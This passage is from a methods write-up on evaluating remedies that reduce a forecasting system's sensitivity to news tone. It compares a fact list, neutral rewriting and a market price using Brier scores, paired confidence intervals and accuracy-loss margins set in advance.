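| Brier score | 0.180 | 0.181 | 0.195 | 0.176 |

All three remedies greatly reduce the tone effect. To confirm a reduction, the tester subtracts the new tone effect from the old one for each question and calculates an interval for the average difference. Finding that the old effect was statistically significant and the new one is not doesn't establish a reduction, because the two could be nearly the same size. The tester should also check good, bad and neutral outcomes separately, in case the remedy has only made opposite effects cancel.

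The market price fails the check on facts because the forecaster now barely responds to the news. It has the best Brier score in the table, so a tester who looked only at tone and accuracy would choose it and miss this failure. As with the tone effect, the tester should decide in advance how much of the fact effect the forecaster may lose, perhaps a tenth.

Neutral rewriting passes the check on facts but makes the forecasts less accurate. This could happen if the tester changed only plain facts, such as the ballot date, which survive the rewriting. The rewriting also removes anger, warnings and other emotional evidence from real articles, and that loss would show up only in forecasts of real events.

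The accuracy check needs resolved questions and can rule out only fairly large losses. Suppose the tester has 400 resolved questions, and the difference in Brier score between the two systems has a standard deviation of 0.10 across questions. The standard error is then 0.005, and a 90 per cent interval extends about 0.008 either side of the average. For the fact list, the interval runs from a gain of 0.007 to a loss of 0.009, so the fact list passes if the tester decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 0.01. For neutral rewriting, the interval runs from a loss of 0.007 to 0.023, so the forecasts have almost certainly become worse.
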